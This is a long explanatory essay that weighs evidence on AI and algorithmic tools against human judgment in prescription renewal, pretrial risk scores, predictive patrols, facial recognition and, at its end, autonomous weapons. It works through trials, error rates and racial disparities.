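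A careful review by the patient's own doctor may be the wrong comparison, though. In May the state considered requiring Doctronic to see patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of this access against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Without the chatbot, many patients might get no renewal at all. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he blamed about 30% of the problem on difficulty getting prescriptions. Those are a company's figures, but the argument is reasonable. A chatbot that makes somewhat more mistakes than a doctor could still lower harm if it keeps enough people on drugs they need.

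It could also increase harm by making it easy to continue drugs that a doctor would have stopped at the next visit. The state had no robust evidence of benefit after three months, and it planned to measure most health outcomes only in later phases. In the second phase, Doctronic will check 10% of the chatbot's decisions. To find out whether patients are better off, someone would also have to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits among the chatbot's users with those among similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the ordinary way.

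## Risk scores and judges in pretrial release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person on a signed promise to return, demand cash bail, or in some places order detention outright. Someone who can't pay the bail stays in jail. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again. The judge still makes the decision, so the score is a form of decision support.

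A defendant released before trial may harm someone else or stall the case by failing to appear in court. But jailing defendants who would have done neither takes away their freedom, and often their jobs, though no court has convicted them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessment tools in use rely on older, simple statistical methods, with very little machine learning. For example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in dozens of jurisdictions, adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning these results into a recommendation.

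They also cite a review in which six pretrial tools had AUC values of 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1, so these tools predict better than chance but make many mistakes.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30. Police later rearrest 14 of the 70, or 20%. The other 30 have no outcome because they were in jail. If the judge had released everyone, police could have rearrested from 14 to 44 of them. This is the selective labels problem, in which a person's decision determines which cases have an outcome.

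Now suppose that a risk score would also have released 70 people, 55 of whom the judge released and 15 of whom the judge jailed. Court records show that 8 of the shared 55 offended. Anywhere from 0 to 15 of the other 15 might have offended if released, so the score's total lies between 8 and 23, compared with the judge's 14. Using the score could have led to anything from 43% fewer new arrests to 64% more.

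We could assume that the 15 would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and record, but this favors the algorithm whenever judges know something useful that isn't in the data. If a fifth of such defendants offend, the 15 add 3 offenders, which brings the total to 11 under the score, compared with 14 under the judge. But the judge may have jailed those 15 for reasons the data don't include, such as a threat against a witness, and then they are more dangerous than their age and record suggest.

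Real data can be just as inconclusive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm, first assuming that every jailed defendant in their sample was harmless, and then that every one would have offended. Between these extremes, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%.

### Using strict and lenient judges

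*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between New York judges to get around much of the problem of missing outcomes. Cases there go to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80 to jail, which leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. The outcomes for all 80 are on record, so the researchers don't have to guess any. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 offended than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better.

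This doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. For them, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

In the resulting simulation, replacing the judges with a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% is mostly a drop in missed court dates.

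Stricter judges in New York should have jailed the next-riskiest defendants, but the extra people they jailed came from across the range of predicted risk. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. Imitation averages out day-to-day variation in their decisions, so some of their errors probably came from inconsistency.

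The case for replacing every judge is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and that an algorithm would do better in the decisions where those errors occur. Whether it would do better across all decisions depended on how one weighs the harm of crime against the harm of jailing people.

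### Two trials of the same score

The Wisconsin bail trial ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judges saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

The score changed decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the court saw the score. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. But the score did not significantly change how many defendants were arrested again before their case ended (28% in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it), nor did it significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

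The study's design could hide a benefit of the score, because the same judge handled cases with and without it and might have carried lessons from one kind to the other, as the Kenyan clinicians probably did. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced this risk by analysing only first arrests, 1,891 of them in the interim data, and still found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

They also compared the judge with the score alone, although the trial had no cases that the score decided by itself. This is possible because the judge and the score often disagreed. Among the cases where the judge didn't see the score, the split was:

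| Number of defendants | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The score and the judge make the same mistakes where they agree, so only their disagreements matter. The judge released the 195 defendants for whom the score recommended cash bail, so their conduct is on record. The judge imposed cash bail on the 89 for whom the score did not recommend it. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved without cash bail, but at most all of them would have stayed out of trouble. So if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, following the score would have meant more needless cash bail than following the judge. This is close to certain, because only about a quarter of all the defendants had a new arrest.

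In the full analysis, too, the score alone would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in how many future offenders went free. Which is better depends on how one weighs the two errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge clearly better for anyone who thinks a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and the score wasn't clearly better at any ratio they tried. In the longer version of the paper, they find that for violent crime the judge does better even if a needless cash bail is only about a third as bad as freeing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime.

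The score's poor showing partly reflects where local officials set the threshold. It recommended cash bail for 36% of the defendants in the table, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A milder formula would have caused fewer needless bails with exactly the same scores. (The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide from the same facts. It was harsher than the judge too, but a general-purpose model with a short prompt is weak evidence about what a purpose-built one could do.)

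In Utah, by contrast, judges were much harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomized trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four counties. Judges there make the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing. In 53% of the cases where they didn't see the score, they imposed cash bail on someone for whom it recommended release. Seeing the score raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from 18% to 24%.

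The judges' extra caution had some basis. Among defendants for whom the score, which judges didn't see, recommended release, 9.8% of those released by judges were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Some of those given bail spent part of that time in jail, where they couldn't be arrested for a new crime, so the judges were probably identifying somewhat riskier people (unless bail itself made them more likely to offend). But the gap is small given that cash bail can put someone in jail.

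Imai and colleagues compare judges' decisions with and without the risk score under many different weights for crime, cash bail and regret over detaining someone needlessly, and don't conclude that either is better overall. The more heavily cash bail counts against a decision, the more often the judge with the score does better than the judge alone. The same score can make one court harsher and another more lenient, depending on how harsh the judges already were.

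### Judges who overrule the algorithm

If judges have information the algorithm lacks, their overrides should improve on its recommendations. Angelova and colleagues tested this using cases from 2016 to 2020 and about 60 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention recommendations.

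To avoid penalising judges for being lenient, the researchers compared each one with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that group with the 85% the algorithm scored as safest. They projected the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released more people. This is less reliable than a randomised trial, but the results held under several projection methods.

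The overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been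 arrested for serious violence, the worse judges detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the score. A difference in method explains much of this apparent contradiction. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better when both released the same number, while the Dane County analysis took the score's recommendations as they stood, including a threshold harsher than the judge's. The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its algorithm from its own defendants' records, while in Dane County, defendants with higher PSA scores were only a little more likely to miss court dates.

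### Why the simulated gains did not appear

The simplicity of the scores that courts use is unlikely to be the main reason, even though the New York simulation used a more advanced model. Angelova and colleagues found that the mid-Atlantic city's score, a sum of points, predicted misconduct about as well as a model like the one used in New York.

A bigger difference is that the simulation replaced judges with an algorithm, while real courts gave judges risk scores as advice. Judges can choose when to follow that advice, and they have aims that the score doesn't account for. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.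 These findings apply only partly to bail, because sentencing comes after conviction and the law lets judges consider punishment as well as risk.

An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, even though the young reoffend most. This leniency leads to some additional crime, but calling it an error assumes that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence, and many people think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

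Judges in Virginia would also have faced a trade-off if they had followed every recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the simulation, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature might have accepted this, since it wanted fewer low-risk people in prison.

Judges also have careers to protect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. A judge who frees someone against the algorithm's advice may expect blame if that person commits a crime, while few voters hear about a person who was jailed unnecessarily.

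The same fear can work in favor of release. Kentucky judges received recommendations in only some cases. The economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases, and suggests that the advice protected judges from blame if things went wrong. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predictions of risk stayed the same, which means the judges were responding to more than information.

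Another possible reason is that the court was mostly choosing between two options with nearly the same result, release on a signature and low cash bail. Jail stops people from committing crimes outside it, but cash bail may not, because many defendants pay it and leave. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of Dane County defendants would offend or miss court if released on a signature but not if they had to post low cash bail, and that the other 95% would do the same thing either way. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could have prevented little. The researchers offer this explanation, along with the PSA's weak predictions, as a best guess.

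It also changes what a "correct" decision means. The usual method counts cash bail as correct for someone who would have offended on release, even if the person pays, goes home and offends anyway. Imai and colleagues designed their method to distinguish between people whom bail would stop from offending, people it wouldn't affect and people it would make more likely to offend.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

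Nearly all these studies measure new crime by new arrests. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the gap between crimes and arrests varies with how many police officers an area has and what they do.

Suppose that 20% of the defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighborhood and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A score trained on these records will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although they behave no differently. Testing the score won't reveal the mistake, because the test uses arrests too, and by that standard the score is accurate. (Predictive patrols, which use past records to decide where officers go, can build the same error into policing itself.)

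The bias can distort the comparison with judges in either direction. A judge who discounts an arrest record because police stop everyone on a certain street may be right about crime and still look wrong in the data, while one who shares the police's assumptions will look more accurate than he is.

Missed court dates are a safer measure than arrests because the court records attendance itself and police patrols have little effect on that record. This makes the New York result more trustworthy, but also weaker evidence about crime. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they counted missed court dates or new arrests, so biased arrest data probably don't explain why most judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm.

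### Racial disparity

Neither the PSA nor most other scores use race, but they use things that vary with it, such as criminal history and age. Whether the score or the judge is worse depends on what one counts as unfair, and two reasonable measures can conflict. Here is an invented score applied to two groups:

| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest if released | 40 | 20 |
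| Rated high-risk | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk and would have a new arrest | 30 | 15 |
| Rated high-risk but would have no new arrest | 30 | 15 |

In both groups, half of the people rated high-risk would be arrested again, so the rating means the same thing for everyone. But among people who would not be arrested again, the score wrongly flags 30 of 60 in group A (50%) and 15 of 80 in group B (19%). When the groups' arrest rates differ like this, a score that wrongly flags anyone can be equal on both measures only if it catches a smaller share of the people who would be arrested again in group A than in group B, which is also unequal. The same is true of a judge, so this is no reason to prefer either one. If the gap in arrest rates comes partly from policing, a score can be fair by the first measure and still pass on the police's bias.

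Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies. It found that pretrial tools mostly predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of color. The review relied on the first kind of measure, and a count of wrongly flagged people might have shown larger racial differences.

In Dane County, following the PSA score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and the harm was clearest for non-white defendants. The score alone would have produced significantly more errors overall for them, while the results for white defendants were ambiguous. Kleinberg and colleagues found the opposite in New York, where their simulated algorithm could reduce racial disparities while also reducing crime or jailing. Both findings can be true because the New York model and the PSA are different tools with different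 thresholds.

Judges can also use a score in ways that add to disparity. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others. An audit of the Kentucky score alone would have missed this, since both groups received the same recommendations.

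## Predictive patrols and facial recognition in policing

Police forces use AI to choose where officers patrol and to identify people from their faces. Patrol software does work that crime analysts used to do by hand. Cameras that scan a crowd for wanted people partly replace officers' judgement about whom to stop, and software that searches a database for a suspect's face partly replaces witnesses and detectives. The evidence is strongest for patrol software, because researchers compared it with analysts in randomized trials.

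### The algorithm and the crime analyst

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a police district into squares 150 meters across and estimates the crime rate in each square *n* at time *t*:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

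The first term, μ, is the square's usual crime rate over the past year. Each crime there, at time $t_n^i$, raises the risk of another, and ω sets how fast this extra risk fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers. Officers get a map of the 20 squares with the highest rates and patrol them when they have time.

The analysts also picked 20 squares and could use any information they liked. Those in Los Angeles spent up to two hours a day on maps and reports of recent crimes. The analyst in Kent, in England, spent three to four hours a day, mostly on where known offenders lived and worked. To compare accuracy, the researchers counted the crimes that fell inside squares officers hadn't been told about:

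| District | Crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm also did better in all three Los Angeles divisions when officers patrolled the squares. Its squares contained 4.2% of crimes, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' squares. Chance is unlikely to explain a lead that held in every division.

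The analysts were a weak benchmark, though, because their squares did no better, statistically, than a map that counted the past week's crimes. They also moved their squares often. In Southwest, only 3% of an analyst's squares were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 62% of the algorithm's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from keeping its squares on blocks that have had a lot of crime all year. A plain map of the past year's crimes might do nearly as well, but the trial didn't include one. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 evidence review, makes a similar point about place-based prediction in general.

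### The 7.4% fall in crime

In a Los Angeles trial, a random draw each day decided whether officers got a map made by an algorithm or one made by an analyst, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial's best-known result, that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%, comes from the algorithm's days alone. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, wrongly describes it as a comparison with the analysts' days.

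On those days, a division had about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the squares. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the 58 the researchers' model predicts with no patrol of the squares, a fall of 7.4%. The same calculation for the analysts' days gives a fall of 3.5%, which is not statistically significant.

Even the comparison with no patrol is doubtful, because the researchers did not randomize how long officers spent in the squares. Officers went when they had time to spare, and they have less spare time on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols prevented none.

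The daily draw allows a better test. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. A rough calculation from the paper's counts for all three divisions puts daily crime about 1% lower with the algorithm, with a 95% interval from about 7% lower to 5% higher. The algorithm may have prevented a few more crimes than the analysts did, but the trial was too small to show it. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data can't establish a larger drop with the algorithm.

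Two of the original paper's authors, Mohler and Brantingham, founded PredPol, the company that sold the software. Mohler and colleagues disclose that five of the seven authors held stock in the company. That financial interest is a reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't invalidate their randomized one.

### Arrests and stops

Sending officers to a neighborhood can harm residents through needless stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues looked for such harm in the arrest records from the Los Angeles trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed the analysts. With the algorithm, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled, but crime there roughly doubled too.

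This is reassuring only about whether the software made arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. If those maps already sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino areas, the software could do the same and the comparison would show no difference. Arrests are also only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police have with the public each year, according to an estimate cited by Brantingham and colleagues. The researchers had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. They think it improbable that these rose while arrests stayed level, but more stops that find nothing would produce that pattern. Nobody has a rate of needless stops per hour of patrol for either the algorithm or the analysts, so the two can't be compared on this harm.

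The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined where the software sent police, using 5.9 million predictions that the software's maker had left on an unsecured server. Neighborhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without any. The algorithm learns from crimes that people report, which avoids some of the bias in arrest data, but reporting also varies. The analysis doesn't compare the predictions with the patrols they replaced, so it can't show which were more lopsided.

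### Poor accuracy and canceled contracts

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the town never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. Reporters asked 38 police departments for patrol locations, and only Plainfield's supplied more than a day's worth.

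The Markup's figure is the share of predictions that came true, so it can't be compared directly with the trials' percentages, which are the share of crimes that fell inside a square. By The Markup's measure, the algorithm in the Los Angeles trial was right about 0.9% of the time and the analysts about 0.5%, so Plainfield's software did about as well as the Los Angeles analysts. Burglary is so rare on any one block on any one day that almost all such predictions will be wrong, whether they come from software or an analyst.

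A more serious problem in Plainfield was that the police didn't use the predictions, so the software couldn't reduce crime however accurate it was. Officers entered only 129 of the predicted locations, and the department told The Markup that even those visits were coincidences.

Independent evidence of benefit is scarce. R Street reports that a randomized trial of a different model, built by the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) collected 161 articles, but R Street reports that only six met the highest standard of evidence.

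Both police forces in the original trials have dropped the software. Kent Police said it was "challenging" to show that the system had reduced crime, according to BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it had, and the department stopped using it in April 2020. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reports that the police chief gave cost as the reason. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was based, banned predictive policing two months later, and NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by American defense lawyers, lists Oakland among the cities that followed. According to The Markup, the company, by then called Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023. These decisions show that police and politicians lost confidence in the product,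 but not that its patrols did more harm than patrols planned by an analyst.

### Scanning a crowd

In live facial recognition, cameras film people walking past and software compares each face with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police, the Met, uses the technology heavily and publishes its results. The table compares a year of the Met's use with a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and a trial by London's rail police.

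| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Rail police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police's annual figures come from its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and from BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force reports more than 2,100 arrests in total and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

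The Met prefers to state its error rate per face scanned, which is about 0.0003%. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to someone an officer has just stopped. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, the 10 false alerts make up at most about 1% of all alerts.

Officers acting on their own suspicion do much worse by that standard. In recent years, around 70% of stops and searches in England and Wales have ended with no further action, according to Home Office figures. But the two figures measure different things. An officer who searches a teenager for a knife is guessing at what is in his pocket, while the camera only has to recognize someone the police already want. A correct alert can also lead to a pointless stop if the person doesn't need arresting, and the Met's count of false alerts excludes those stops. The fairest test would compare the cameras with officers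 looking for the same people on the same street, but the published figures don't include that comparison.

The volume effect matters here too. If officers keep searching as many people as before, even a very accurate camera increases the number of innocent people stopped. The camera may still be worthwhile because of the people it helps police catch. More than 1,000 of the first roughly 1,400 people arrested through the system were later charged or cautioned, and over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved suspected violence against women and girls.

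The Met credits the Croydon pilot with a 10.5% fall in crime, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial*. This is only a before-and-after comparison, with the same months a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 170 arrests take about 100 hours, which suggests that the cameras ran for only a small part of the six months. Arresting 170 wanted people could well have prevented some crimes, but the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar places without cameras to estimate how many. (Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* has the pilot's figures for faces and false alerts.)

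### How a tiny error rate adds up

Suppose a camera wrongly flags one innocent person in 300,000, about the Met's rate, and catches 80% of the wanted people who pass. The chance that an alert is correct depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd:

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Here *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *s* is the share of them the software catches, and *f* is the rate of false alerts among everyone else. If 3 million people pass and 1,000 of them are wanted, the software produces 800 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 99% of alerts are correct. If only 10 of the 3 million are wanted, the same software produces 8 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so most of the people it flags are innocent.

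The rail police trial came close to the second case. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. It produced one false match, though its rate of false alerts per face was slightly lower than the Met's.

The number of innocent people flagged also grows with the number of faces scanned. At a rate of one false match per 300,000 faces, cameras that scanned 10 million faces a day would wrongly flag about 33 people a day, or 12,000 a year. Doubling the watchlist would roughly double the chance of a false match, because the software compares every passer-by with every face on the list. We therefore can't predict from the Met's present record how many innocent people a much larger system would stop.

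### Searching for a suspect

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. They take a picture of the offender, often from a security camera, and search for similar faces in a database of mugshots or other photographs. The software typically returns a list of the closest matches, even when the offender isn't in the database.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported that, as of June, the technology had been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports her allegation that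 police in North Dakota treated a face match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest.

The count of a dozen or so wrongful arrests is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that a facial recognition search led police to them. It can't be converted to a rate, because there is no reliable national count of how many searches American police run, how many arrests follow, or how many of those arrests are mistaken. The rate of wrongful arrest is also unknown for cases that rest on a witness or a detective's hunch. So nobody can say whether facial recognition has raised or lowered the share of arrests that are wrong.

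Studies of accuracy give only indirect evidence, but they suggest that the human alternatives are poor. A review for the American Psychology-Law Society by Gary Wells and colleagues (2020) pooled field studies of real police lineups, which mix the suspect with "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent. About a quarter of all witnesses picked a filler, as did more than a third of those who picked anyone. Police don't arrest fillers, so these mistakes do little direct harm, but they show how often a confident-looking choice can be wrong. Witnesses presumably pick innocent suspects too, and in a real case nobody can detect that mistake at the time.

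Trained specialists do much better. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested how well people could judge whether pairs of difficult photographs showed the same person. Professional face examiners had a median AUC, the measure used for risk scores, of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students and 0.5 for guessing. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96. One examiner combined with that algorithm did better than two examiners together.

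The study does not show that a database search is safer than an examiner. It used a fixed set of pairs, while a search picks out the most similar faces from perhaps millions, so the innocent people it finds are unusually hard to tell from the offender. A search also exposes many more people to suspicion, whereas an unreliable witness mainly endangers people whom the police already suspect. Without a search, police in North Dakota would probably never have heard of a grandmother in Tennessee.

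### When a witness confirms the wrong match

Many police forces treat a face match as a lead that officers must check. Showing the person's photograph to a witness is a weak check, because the software chose that person for looking like the offender. A witness who remembers the offender's face may pick the person because of the same resemblance.

Suppose there is an even chance that a suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a lineup 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would look no more like the offender than the other people in the lineup do, and the witness might pick them 5% of the time. An identification then means a 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%, chance of guilt. If police found the suspect through a face search, an innocent suspect would closely resemble the offender, and the witness might pick them 30% of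 the time. An identification then means a 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 67%, chance of guilt. These numbers are invented, but a detective who ignores the resemblance will always overestimate the chance of guilt.

The human check on a face match can be even weaker when the person making it did not see the crime. Before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches, they showed his photograph to a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft. Her choice added almost nothing to the software's match because both relied on the same footage. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city's police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match followed by a photo lineup.

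Evidence unrelated to a person's appearance is a much better check. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio alleges that the department's own policy already barred detectives from relying on a match alone. If so, the department had a rule requiring human checks, but it didn't protect him.

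### Errors by race and sex

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 were of Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a difference. But by a simple calculation, eight or more out of 10 would be surprising unless roughly 45% or more of the people scanned were Black, and about 14% of Londoners are. The Met may send its cameras to areas with larger Black populations, though no London borough comes near 45%. People tend to be mistaken for others of the same race, so a watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce this pattern without any fault in the software, but innocent Black Londoners would still bear most of the errors.

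The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many of the facial recognition algorithms it tested falsely matched African and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as Eastern European ones, and women more often than men. Some of the algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference between groups, so the size of the disparity depends heavily on which algorithm a police force buys.

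It also depends on the threshold. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the facial recognition tool that police use to search their national database. At a lower threshold, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%.

Human witnesses also make more mistakes with faces of another race. Meissner and Brigham (2001) pooled decades of experiments and found that people were about one and a half times as likely to mistake a stranger for someone they had seen before if the stranger was of another race. That gap is much smaller than the one in the British test, but people make far more mistakes overall, and no study has tested witnesses and the software on the same searches.

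## The argument that autonomous weapons would spare civilians

An autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. Defenders of these weapons often argue that they could save civilian lives, because soldiers protect civilians so badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), considers it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

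Two of those laws matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers break these laws, or kill civilians by mistake, largely because of fear, anger, fatigue and bias.
2. Machines don't have these failings.
3. Sensors and software will become at least as good as soldiers at recognizing lawful targets.
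4. Autonomous weapons will therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers, and fewer civilians will die.

Arkin adds that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

### Soldiers under stress

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low anger. These are self-reports, so they may understate the abuse, and they don't measure the rate of unlawful killing.

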